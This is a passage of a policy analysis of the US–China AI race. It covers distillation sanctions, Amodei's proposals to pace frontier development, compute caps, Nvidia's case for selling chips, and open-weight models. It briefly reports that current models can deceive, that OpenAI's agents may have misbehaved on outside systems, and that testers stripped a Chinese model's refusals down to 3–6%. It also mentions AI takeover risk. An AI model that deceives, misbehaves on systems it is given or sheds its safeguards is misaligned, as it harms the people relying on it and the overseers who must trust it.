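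The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on 22 April, according to the bill tracker The Lobby. It still needed votes in the full House and the Senate, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it.

On 23 April, without waiting for Congress, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signed a memo promising to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with American companies and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

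Two further bills would help developers defend themselves. The first, from Senator Banks, the Democrat Adam Schiff and two members of the House, would let companies share information about attacks (Whitesides' office, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). A company that spots a suspicious network of accounts may now hesitate to tell its competitors for fear of breaking antitrust law. The Congressional Record shows that Schiff and Banks also submitted the proposal as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The second bill would have a federal standards agency write advice on stopping distillation attacks (Derek Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

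### Fedasiuk's line between distillation and fraud

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and Kratsios accused the company of copying Anthropic's model Fable on a platform built to evade detection. Some people in Washington wanted to ban Chinese models from American infrastructure. Others, especially software engineers who relied on those models, denied that anyone had done anything wrong. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk 2026) rejects both views and argues that the government should impose sanctions on Chinese companies that commit fraud on an industrial scale, but leave distillation itself alone.

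Fedasiuk has practical reasons for this. Every AI company distils, if only from its own larger models to make cheaper ones. A ban on distillation would also be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can save a model's answers and use them as training data later. And if American companies could make their models impossible to distil, they would protect two or three leading developers but hurt everyone else who wants to build on their work. Fraud is easier to define, because opening thousands of accounts under false names is dishonest whatever a company does with the answers.

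He also thinks the United States already has the legal powers it needs. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) doubts that existing laws against computer fraud and trade-secret theft are enough against a coordinated, state-backed campaign. The two positions are closer than they look, because a company in Beijing can ignore an American court more easily than the loss of American technology, and the government can already add companies to the Entity List. H.R. 8283 would mainly add deadlines, a public list and regular reports to Congress, which would make it harder for a president to drop the matter.

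Fedasiuk thinks stopping the attacks would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He points out that the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 came mostly from a change in its reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its swarms of cooperating agents itself. In the toy model, this means h is well above zero.

### Why the channels are hard to close

A company under sanctions can sign up under other names. SCSP notes that Anthropic reported about 49,000 fraudulent accounts in its disclosures of February and June 2026. Anthropic attributes nearly 25,000 of them to operators affiliated with Alibaba. When a developer closes some accounts, the operators can open others. Blocking a whole transfer station could also cut off customers who only want to use the model. Hansen supports H.R. 8283 but concedes that new accounts can get around the sanctions.

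Open weights make distillation even harder to stop. If one Chinese company distils Claude and publishes the resulting model's weights, every other company in China can learn from that model without querying Claude, and sanctions on the first company would come too late to prevent this. Just Security calls this a "distillation cascade" and cites an analysis that found signs of it among Chinese developers.

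The rules can still have an effect without ending copying. In the toy model, halving k is enough. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because they think it has a large influence relative to how hard it is to fix. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. People still disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation and how much a crackdown could achieve.

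The rules would also burden American companies. Cloud providers and developers would have to screen customers for links to companies on the Entity List, including affiliates with different names. Freezing a Chinese company's property, a stronger measure, could interfere with payments and licences, which would create problems for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The Center for Data Innovation wants changes to H.R. 8283 so that it does not discourage legitimate research. American companies could give Chinese labs less to learn from by publishing less and releasing models later, but American universities and start-ups learn from those papers and models too. Customers tired of identity checks can download a Chinese model instead, which would lead to the loss of influence that Leavy warned about.

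More seriously, h and k are not independent. A company copies when that is cheaper than doing the work itself, so if copying becomes harder, it will spend more on its own research. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes China's reliance on distillation to its shortage of compute, and FDD Action (2026) calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls. But companies that are short of chips also have a strong incentive to find more efficient methods of their own, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes. If American labs slowed to half speed and Chinese companies responded by raising h from 4 to 6, the lead in the toy model would disappear.

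Limited access to chips restricts how much Chinese labs could speed up their own research, because experiments take compute even when the ideas are original. A government that wants to slow its own companies without losing its lead therefore has to consider the rival's access to chips as well as its copying. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) goes further and sees the real American advantage more in having about nine times as much compute than in being a few months ahead in research.

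## The case for denying China chips and spending the lead on caution

Some people want to keep advanced chips out of China so that the United States stays well ahead, and to use the time this gains to make American developers more careful. With a large lead, the United States could accept domestic rules that would seem too risky if China were close behind. Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of this position, though he argued for chip controls long before he argued for a slowdown.

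### From keeping the lead to spending it

In January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027. Later that month, after DeepSeek had released R1, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that building such systems would take millions of chips. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have these systems, at least for a while. Because AI can help to build better AI, that temporary lead might become a lasting one. At this stage he wanted America to keep its lead rather than use it to proceed more cautiously.

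Anthropic soon proposed a modest restriction at home as well. In March 2025 it asked the White House to oversee tests of models for national security risks and to tighten chip controls, as Jones (2025) reports in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. Later that year it opposed selling China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits. According to Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, and sales would not stop China's government from pursuing self-reliance. In June 2026 Amodei published another essay, along with a proposal for a law on testing frontier models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the essay's plan for democracies to use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

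The word "pacing" comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed in late July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in Lifland et al.), but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

Amodei took up the term in September. When people first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone significantly, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour. He thinks a lead is now worth using for an extra year or two of work on alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the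 goals their developers intend, because that work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

### Three steps and five principles

His September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for competitors.
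2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators come first because a company will not believe a competitor's promise to slow down unless someone can inspect that competitor from the inside. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the last step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

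He still rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that a halt would forgo great benefits, especially in medicine. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Of these reasons, only the worry about authoritarian states depends on China. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely would reject his conclusion even if China were not competing.

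The November essay turns the plan into five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them, and they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess each frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models and could block an internal training run as well as a release.
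3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require the access that Anthropic now gives voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let an agency extend this.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would block the training or deployment of models that reach set capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.

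The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. This acceleration prompted Amodei's September essay. Companies already use AI to help build new models. Amodei wants to stop them from reaching the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

Parekh observes that the testing and pacing rules together come close to a licence to train. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the regulations. This is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI asked for in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei therefore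 backs three chip bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Anthropic has begun to give up some of its own lead for caution. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Parekh adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, and that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

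Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts the usual American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months. If every American company lost six weeks and China lost none, that would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. If only one company were delayed, the American lead would shrink much less, because its American competitors would carry on.

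### What nine times the compute buys

A lead of a few months is too short for the US to slow down for a year or two and stay ahead. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, argues that America's ninefold advantage in compute makes a slowdown of that length possible. Parrack credits the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and Lennart Heim of RAND with making the argument earlier.

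Several companies share the American compute, and by Parrack's estimate one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. That does not make its research 3.5 times as fast, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack takes the advantage in speed to be about 1.9 times when both labs have equally capable models. If research speed grows as a power *a* of compute, then

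3.5^*a* = 1.9, so *a* = ln(1.9) ÷ ln(3.5) ≈ 0.51

which is close to a square root. An American lab that gives up part of its research compute therefore loses a smaller part of its speed. The last column below adds the toy model from the discussion of copying. It shows where the American lead would settle if the Chinese lab also copied, with the same illustrative strength as before (k = 1):

| Research compute the US lab keeps | Compared with the rival's | Research speed compared with the rival's | Compute freed | Lead after copying |
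|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 0% | 5.6 months |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 43% | 3.5 months |
| 29% | equal | equal | 71% | none |

The American lab has 3.5 times its rival's compute, so it can match the rival's speed with about 29% of its own. This holds however speed grows with compute, as long as equal compute gives equal speed. If speed grows as the square root of compute, using twice the rival's amount makes the lab about 1.4 times as fast and leaves 43% of its compute for safety, security and customers. Parrack concludes that the United States could slow down and still increase its lead.

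Copying weakens that conclusion. In the toy model, when the rival can copy, even a leader with twice the rival's research spending ends up with a lead that levels off at three and a half months. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal or distil its way to parity, and argues for slowing down to give companies time to secure their models. The risk of copying also means that the calculation works best after they have done so.

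He thinks slower development might lose no time at all. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and the company notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. A steadier company might avoid such setbacks. The argument is plausible but rests on one company's bad year, and a slower company can have failed training runs too.

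The compute advantage also matters for using AI. Even with models no better than China's, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Parrack treats nine as a minimum. Count China's compute as 1 and America's as 9, and suppose China puts half of its chips into research. If American research uses the same amount, the compute left for other work compares as follows:

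(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that all American research together uses only 0.5 units, or less than 6% of the country's compute. In Parrack's scenario, each frontier lab separately matches China's research compute. If four labs do so, the ratio is (9 − 2) ÷ 0.5 = 14. The calculation also assumes that chips suit research and deployment equally well, and that American and Chinese models do the same amount of work per chip. The ratio of nine is uncertain too. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven, which would lower 17 to 13. None of these corrections removes the American advantage in deployment.

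### How a cap on research compute would work

To use the lead in this way, a government or a group of companies must know how much compute each company uses for research. Dean and Larsen propose audited disclosures that would show this. Each company would convert its different chips to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs that run on them. A job would count as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The company would also have to count customer traffic as capabilities work if it later trains on the results, and report idle chips separately.

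In their example, when capabilities research shrinks, the share of the company's compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. The shares for safeguards against misuse and for other non-capabilities research each rise from 4% to 11%. The company keeps its chips in use and can earn more from them, which is the main economic advantage of a cap over a halt. It can also keep buying chips, so the national advantage in compute need not shrink.

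Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven improvement in AI, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the year to set up a more lasting regime. Under the square-root rule, cutting capabilities work from 66% to 15% of a company's compute slows its research to about 48% of its former speed, so an event 11 months away would move to 23 months away.

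However, a cap on the *share* of compute weakens as a company grows. If a company has 4.4 times as many chips, 15% of them can do as much research as 66% could before. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a company capped at 15% would return to its old level of research compute in about a year. To keep research slow for longer, the regulator would have to lower the cap repeatedly or set it as a fixed number of chip-hours.

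Lifland and colleagues pursue the same goal by setting minimum shares of compute instead. Besides the 25% for published safety research, companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving outside users. The government would test how capable the companies' models were becoming and adjust the shares. Other options include a temporary pause, in which all compute goes to serving users, and a limit on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk a month. A steady risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year.

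These proposals are stricter than Parrack's numbers comfortably support. Suppose a Chinese lab also spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research. An American lab with 3.5 times as many chips can then match it by spending 19%. A 15% cap would make the American lab about 11% slower than its rival, so it would lose 1.3 months of lead over a year, before any copying. The minimum shares of 70% and 25% leave only 5% for everything else. At that level the American lab would do capabilities research at about half the Chinese lab's speed and lose nearly six months a year. That loss might be worth accepting for safety, but the United States could not sustain it for long without an agreement with China.

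Amodei no longer favours a compute cap. According to Parekh, he suggested in September that governments could either limit research compute or block models that reached dangerous capability levels without adequate safeguards, and he now prefers blocking because it rewards companies for making models safer. Blocking also makes it harder to predict how much of the lead would be lost. A cap slows research by a roughly calculable amount, but a company whose model is blocked has to wait until it solves the safety problem.

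### Pooled chips, failed controls and a lost lead

Parrack considers three ways in which the compute argument might fail. One is that the Chinese government could pool its companies' chips while American companies went on working separately. If the leading Chinese lab has a fifth of China's compute, the American lab, with 3.5 times as much, has the equivalent of 70% of China's total. If China then put half its chips into a single project, the American lab would need 71% of its own compute to match it, leaving little for caution. But half of China's compute is less than 6% of America's, so the project would be small compared with the United States as a whole. Pooling is therefore dangerous mainly if American law prevents companies from pooling their chips too, which is one reason Amodei's second step needs the government.

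Export controls could also fail while American companies were holding back. If smuggling, foreign data centres or Chinese manufacturing halved the compute ratio every year, the American lab would lose its 3.5-fold advantage in about 1.8 years and then need all its compute to keep up. But chips take time to make and install, so a government that tracked them could raise the cap as the ratio fell. The slowdown should then end before America loses the lead, though a government that did not track chips might notice too late. How well the controls have worked so far is disputed.

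A lead can also disappear by accident, for instance because nobody outside China knows how good an unreleased Chinese model is. If China were three months ahead and American labs returned to full speed, their compute advantage would let them move at 1.9 times China's pace and catch up in a little over three months. This estimate assumes equally capable models, but in this case China's would be better. If better models greatly speed up research, China's research could accelerate enough to cancel the American advantage in chips. American labs can most reliably catch up while AI does only a modest share of the research, so a cautious government would want to use its lead early and keep some in reserve later.

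### How much to spend, and who decides

Critics who fear AI more than China consider Amodei's plan far too timid. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI becomes uncontrollable after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that point by 84 days, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 12 to 18 months. The longer delay is substantial, and it is also at least as long as the whole American lead. The true delay would be shorter, because companies could continue research with their older models. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

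Alexander (2026) rejects stopping alone in *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Alexander would prefer a global pause, but as a fallback he would have the careful companies pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts and "burn the lead" on alignment research. He would have them pause as late as possible, because the most advanced models are the most useful for that work. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that a company could pause by itself, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. The option to resume limits the loss if the pause fails. Alexander's plan requires the companies to know how far behind their rivals are, because a two-month error could use up a two-month lead.

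Who should control the use of the lead remains an open question, even if the amount set aside for caution is sensible. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors can influence a bank because the government can punish it. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power behind it.

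Amodei's November proposals largely answer this objection, because they call for an agency that could block a training run, which is the power Karpf finds missing. But Congress has not created such an agency, and Amodei describes Anthropic's present measures as experiments. OpenAI published its own call for shared limits on the same day, but Parekh notes that it includes no government role or enforcement. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the delay. Investors apparently did not expect six weeks of caution to cost the company much, which is consistent with Amodei's claim that there is room for caution and also with Karpf's suspicion that it requires little sacrifice.

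Mowshowitz supports much of the legislation but doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei says that Anthropic can do more to move competitors towards safer practices when it leads, but concedes that leading also accelerates the field. If Anthropic's practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the harm from acceleration may outweigh the benefit of its example.

The choice of which countries would set the pace is also disputed. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a biological weapon or a system that escapes control would also harm countries outside the alliance, so rules for such risks need to include them. Amodei's third step includes reaching out to China, but the chip controls would stay in place during the talks. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips, did not join the September call to slow down and has opposed Amodei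 on China throughout 2026.

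## The case for selling chips and spreading American AI

Huang thinks the United States will stay ahead if the rest of the world, China included, builds its AI on American technology. "We want the world to be built on American tech stack," he told reporters in October 2025, according to Malay Mail (2025). The stack includes chips and their software, models, and applications. On this view, banning chip sales to China pushes customers toward Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and limiting American open-weight models pushes users toward Qwen and DeepSeek.

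Amodei measures leadership by the months between the best American and Chinese models, while the Trump administration measured it by market share, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, suggested counting the tokens (small units of text) that models process on each country's technology, though that would be hard to do. If market share is what matters, a domestic rule does harm when it makes American products more expensive or harder to get, but matters much less when it only delays a training run.

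### How chip sales could keep China dependent

Huang made his fullest case in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It runs roughly like this:

1. Nvidia earns money in China, which Huang puts at about 40% of the world's technology industry, and can spend it on designing better chips.
2. Chinese developers keep writing their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Their code and tools then fit Nvidia's chips, and switching to another maker takes a lot of work.
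3. Huawei has to compete at home against better chips, so it sells fewer of its own and has less money to improve them.
4. Chinese open-weight models run best on American chips because their developers tuned them there. A company in India that downloads one then has a reason to buy American hardware.

Huang says half the world's AI developers are in China, and he fears that under a ban they will build models that run best on Huawei's chips, which Huawei can then sell abroad. In May he said Huawei was already "flourishing in our absence" and exporting (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* also credits CUDA with protecting Nvidia from competitors, and warns that China could protect its own technology the same way.

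David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, warned in September 2025 that stopping American chip sales abroad could give Huawei the advantage, Webull reports. Huawei had just unveiled a new chip, and Beijing had ordered Chinese companies to stop buying certain Nvidia processors. "China is not desperate for our chips," Sacks wrote. *Keeping NVIDIA Chips Out of China Could Be a Gift to Beijing* (Bolt, 2026) reports a similar view from Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Trump has defended limited sales as a way to keep Beijing dependent on American technology, according to *Trump Backs Limited AI Chip Sales to China Despite Security Concerns* (Davis, 2026).

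Huang has said that China should not get Blackwell or Rubin, Nvidia's most advanced generations of chips (Wccftech), and that American labs should have the first chance to buy new chips.

The official export programme excludes China. Under the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of hardware, models, software and applications for countries that join an American AI alliance, and agencies such as the Export-Import Bank help arrange the deals. Each proposal must name its target countries and comply with export controls, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Action Plan also calls for denying advanced compute to adversaries and checking where chips end up. It applies Huang's reasoning to third countries but not to China. Huang would answer that these markets are connected, because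 Huawei can use the money and experience it gains in China to compete elsewhere.

### Would China end up with less compute?

The main objection to selling chips to China is that Chinese companies can also use them to train AI models. Patel's example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security holes in software. Anthropic built it before any Chinese company had an equivalent, and gave American companies early access so they could repair their systems. Patel argued that a Chinese company with more chips might have built such a model first. Huang replied that China already has enough compute to do so, since it has abundant energy and can link large numbers of older chips.

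Patel pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the rest of Huang's case. If Nvidia's chips are good enough to beat Huawei's in China, Chinese companies must be losing something without them. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That explains Huawei's sales but does not show that China does equally well with Huawei's chips.

A little algebra shows what is at stake. Suppose Nvidia sells China N units of compute, and each unit replaces r units that Huawei would have sold:

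extra compute for China = N × (1 − r)

sales lost by Huawei = N × r

If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, American chip sales to China would displace few of Huawei's. China would get nearly all the extra compute, and Huawei would hardly suffer. If Huawei has chips to spare, American sales would displace more of its own, which would hurt Huawei more and help Chinese AI less. Huang's argument is therefore stronger if Huawei is short of customers than if it can't make enough chips. Patel put Huawei's 910C at a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's H200. Huang said Chinese companies simply use twice as many, but that requires manufacturing more chips.

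Krishnan's case for sales depends on what happens later, because Huawei grows more slowly if it earns less. For illustration, suppose Huawei makes 1 unit of compute in the first year. Its output doubles every year under a ban, but grows by only half each year if Nvidia also sells China 1 unit a year. China's accumulated compute would then be:

| End of year | With a ban | With sales |
|---|---|---|
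| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 15 | 12.1 |

With these sales, China has more compute for three years and less after that. Patel thinks the next few years are critical, so he should reject this trade-off, while someone who expects a long commercial contest might accept it. The example also favors Huang's argument, because if Nvidia's sales doubled every year too, China would have more compute throughout. The more Nvidia sells in China, the less its sales hold back Chinese compute, and the more the case for selling has to rest on dependence on American technology.

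The argument for making China dependent on American chips is weaker if China refuses to depend on them. Huang has said that the Chinese military would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut them off at any time (Tom's Hardware). Beijing can apply the same logic to its AI companies, and its order to stop buying certain Nvidia processors suggests that it has. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told Congress that China is pursuing the full stack, including chips. Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* blames the 2022 controls for accelerating China's push for self-sufficiency. They may well have done so, but if Washington lifted them now, Beijing would still know that they could be imposed again.

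Patel also doubted that sales create much loyalty. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies still built successful electric cars and phones. Huang objected that drivers can change brands overnight, whereas software ties people to a type of chip. But Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips. Huang is right that this takes a lot of engineering, which a small company may not be able to afford. The large labs that build frontier models are therefore probably the least tied to CUDA.

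Scarcity makes the trade worse for the United States. American labs say they are short of compute, and TSMC and the makers of memory chips limit how much Nvidia can produce. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, one sold to China is one that another customer does not get. Take Parrack's estimate that America has nine times China's compute. Moving 1% of the American total to China would cut the ratio to about 8.2:

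(9 − 0.09) ÷ (1 + 0.09) ≈ 8.2

Nvidia would have earned the money anyway, so the sale would add little to its research budget. The objection is weaker for older chips if they use factory capacity that newer ones do not need.

### Money on both sides

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the American government stopped its sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*. The company's financial interest in selling to China has since become a political problem. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026, then reinstated him 11 days later after hearing from senior levels of the government. Much of the controversy concerned Megaspeed, a customer that reportedly rented computing power to Chinese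 companies. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits.

The labs that favour controls have money at stake too. Anthropic competes with Chinese models, and it rents chips that Chinese companies would otherwise bid for. Huang complained to Patel that the policy sacrifices Nvidia's market "all for the benefit of one company". These interests don't prove either side wrong, but they are a reason to check the numbers. Huang told Patel that the United States has 100 times more compute than anywhere else, which is far above Parrack's estimate. He also called China's compute "enormous" when arguing that controls were pointless.

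### Selling chips and regulating at home

People who want to sell chips often dislike domestic rules too, but one view doesn't require the other. Sacks held both. He said China was only three to six months behind and warned that strict American regulation could cede the market (TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*), and in January 2026 he blamed "pessimism" about AI for endangering the lead (Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). The Action Plan combines less regulation at home with tighter export controls, much as Lehane did for OpenAI. Amodei wants restrictions in both places. The Washington Examiner article opposes broad chip controls but calls thoughtful guardrails on AI "necessary".

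Huang's objections are narrower than Sacks's and mainly concern chip controls and limits on open models. When Patel raised the danger of AI cyberattacks, Huang proposed talks with China and its researchers. He also thinks that frightening the public about AI does the country a disservice, so he is unlikely to support a slowdown.

### The same argument for open weights

Leavy warns that limits on American open models would push developers towards Chinese ones. An article in the Washington Examiner argues that the same is true of foreign governments that want AI under their own control. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* adds that such limits might do little to improve safety, because foreign open models would remain available.

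On 24 July 2026 Nvidia and 24 other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and a16z, published an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers cannot control weights once they release them, but argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. More than 200 organisations eventually signed. OpenAI and Google did, but Anthropic did not, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Free models also help Nvidia's business, because everyone who downloads one needs chips to run it. This includes Chinese models, and Huang has said America wins when they run best on American infrastructure (24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia* (2026)).

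The argument is strong for capabilities that Chinese open models already have, but weaker at the frontier. If an American company published a model better than any Chinese one, Chinese companies could download it and learn from it, and so could criminals. Beijing is also moving towards security reviews for frontier models and may keep the most sensitive ones at home, according to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. If it does, a narrow American limit on the most dangerous open models might leave people with no Chinese equivalent to switch to.

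### The House chairmen's report

American companies already use Chinese models widely. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model, and Anysphere's use of it became public only when an independent developer noticed. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, where the highest-ranked American model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

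The chairmen compare this to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion on replacing it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee warn that models are harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can adapt and rename them. They also say that state support lets Chinese developers charge prices American companies struggle to match, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

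DoorDash's evidence suggests the comparison is strained. The company told the committees that it could take up to six months to replace a Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer. The security concerns are harder to dismiss. Testers reduced the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. The model can also build complete cyberattack tools by itself.

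The chairmen's proposals would bar Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Other companies could keep using them. The Department of Homeland Security had already ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to ChinaTechNews' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the administration was also considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Such bans also restrict American companies, and they will raise costs if the chairmen are right that no American open model competes on price and performance.

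The chairmen therefore want the government to give American open-weight developers computing power and to buy their products. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, suggests a deal with the large labs instead. These labs want a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers now hesitate to rely on American open models partly because releases are irregular.

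The proposal would help with Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate, and it shows that a domestic rule can be designed to spread American AI. But its two conditions could conflict. If evaluators keep rejecting the most capable models, releases fall behind schedule and developers still have the same reason to choose Qwen. If evaluators feel pressure to meet the schedule, they may approve a release that nobody can take back.

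## Criticism of the race framing

Huang and Amodei disagree about chips, but both want America to stay ahead of China. Other writers object to treating AI policy as a race at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a racing government as one whose AI policy aims above all at reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A racing government avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. In the United States this means light regulation at home and export controls, as in the 2025 Action Plan.

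### How AI policy became a race

China's government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in 2017. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes the plan as the country's central document on AI targets. Its best-known target was to lead the world in AI by 2030. In the same year, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes him as the epitome of the belief that such a technology could suddenly shift power between states.

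The US National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States within a decade. Katzke and Futerman (2024) report in *The Manhattan Trap* that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They add that this had not yet become policy, and that most policymakers in Washington wanted a general technological advantage over China rather than a race to build one particular system.

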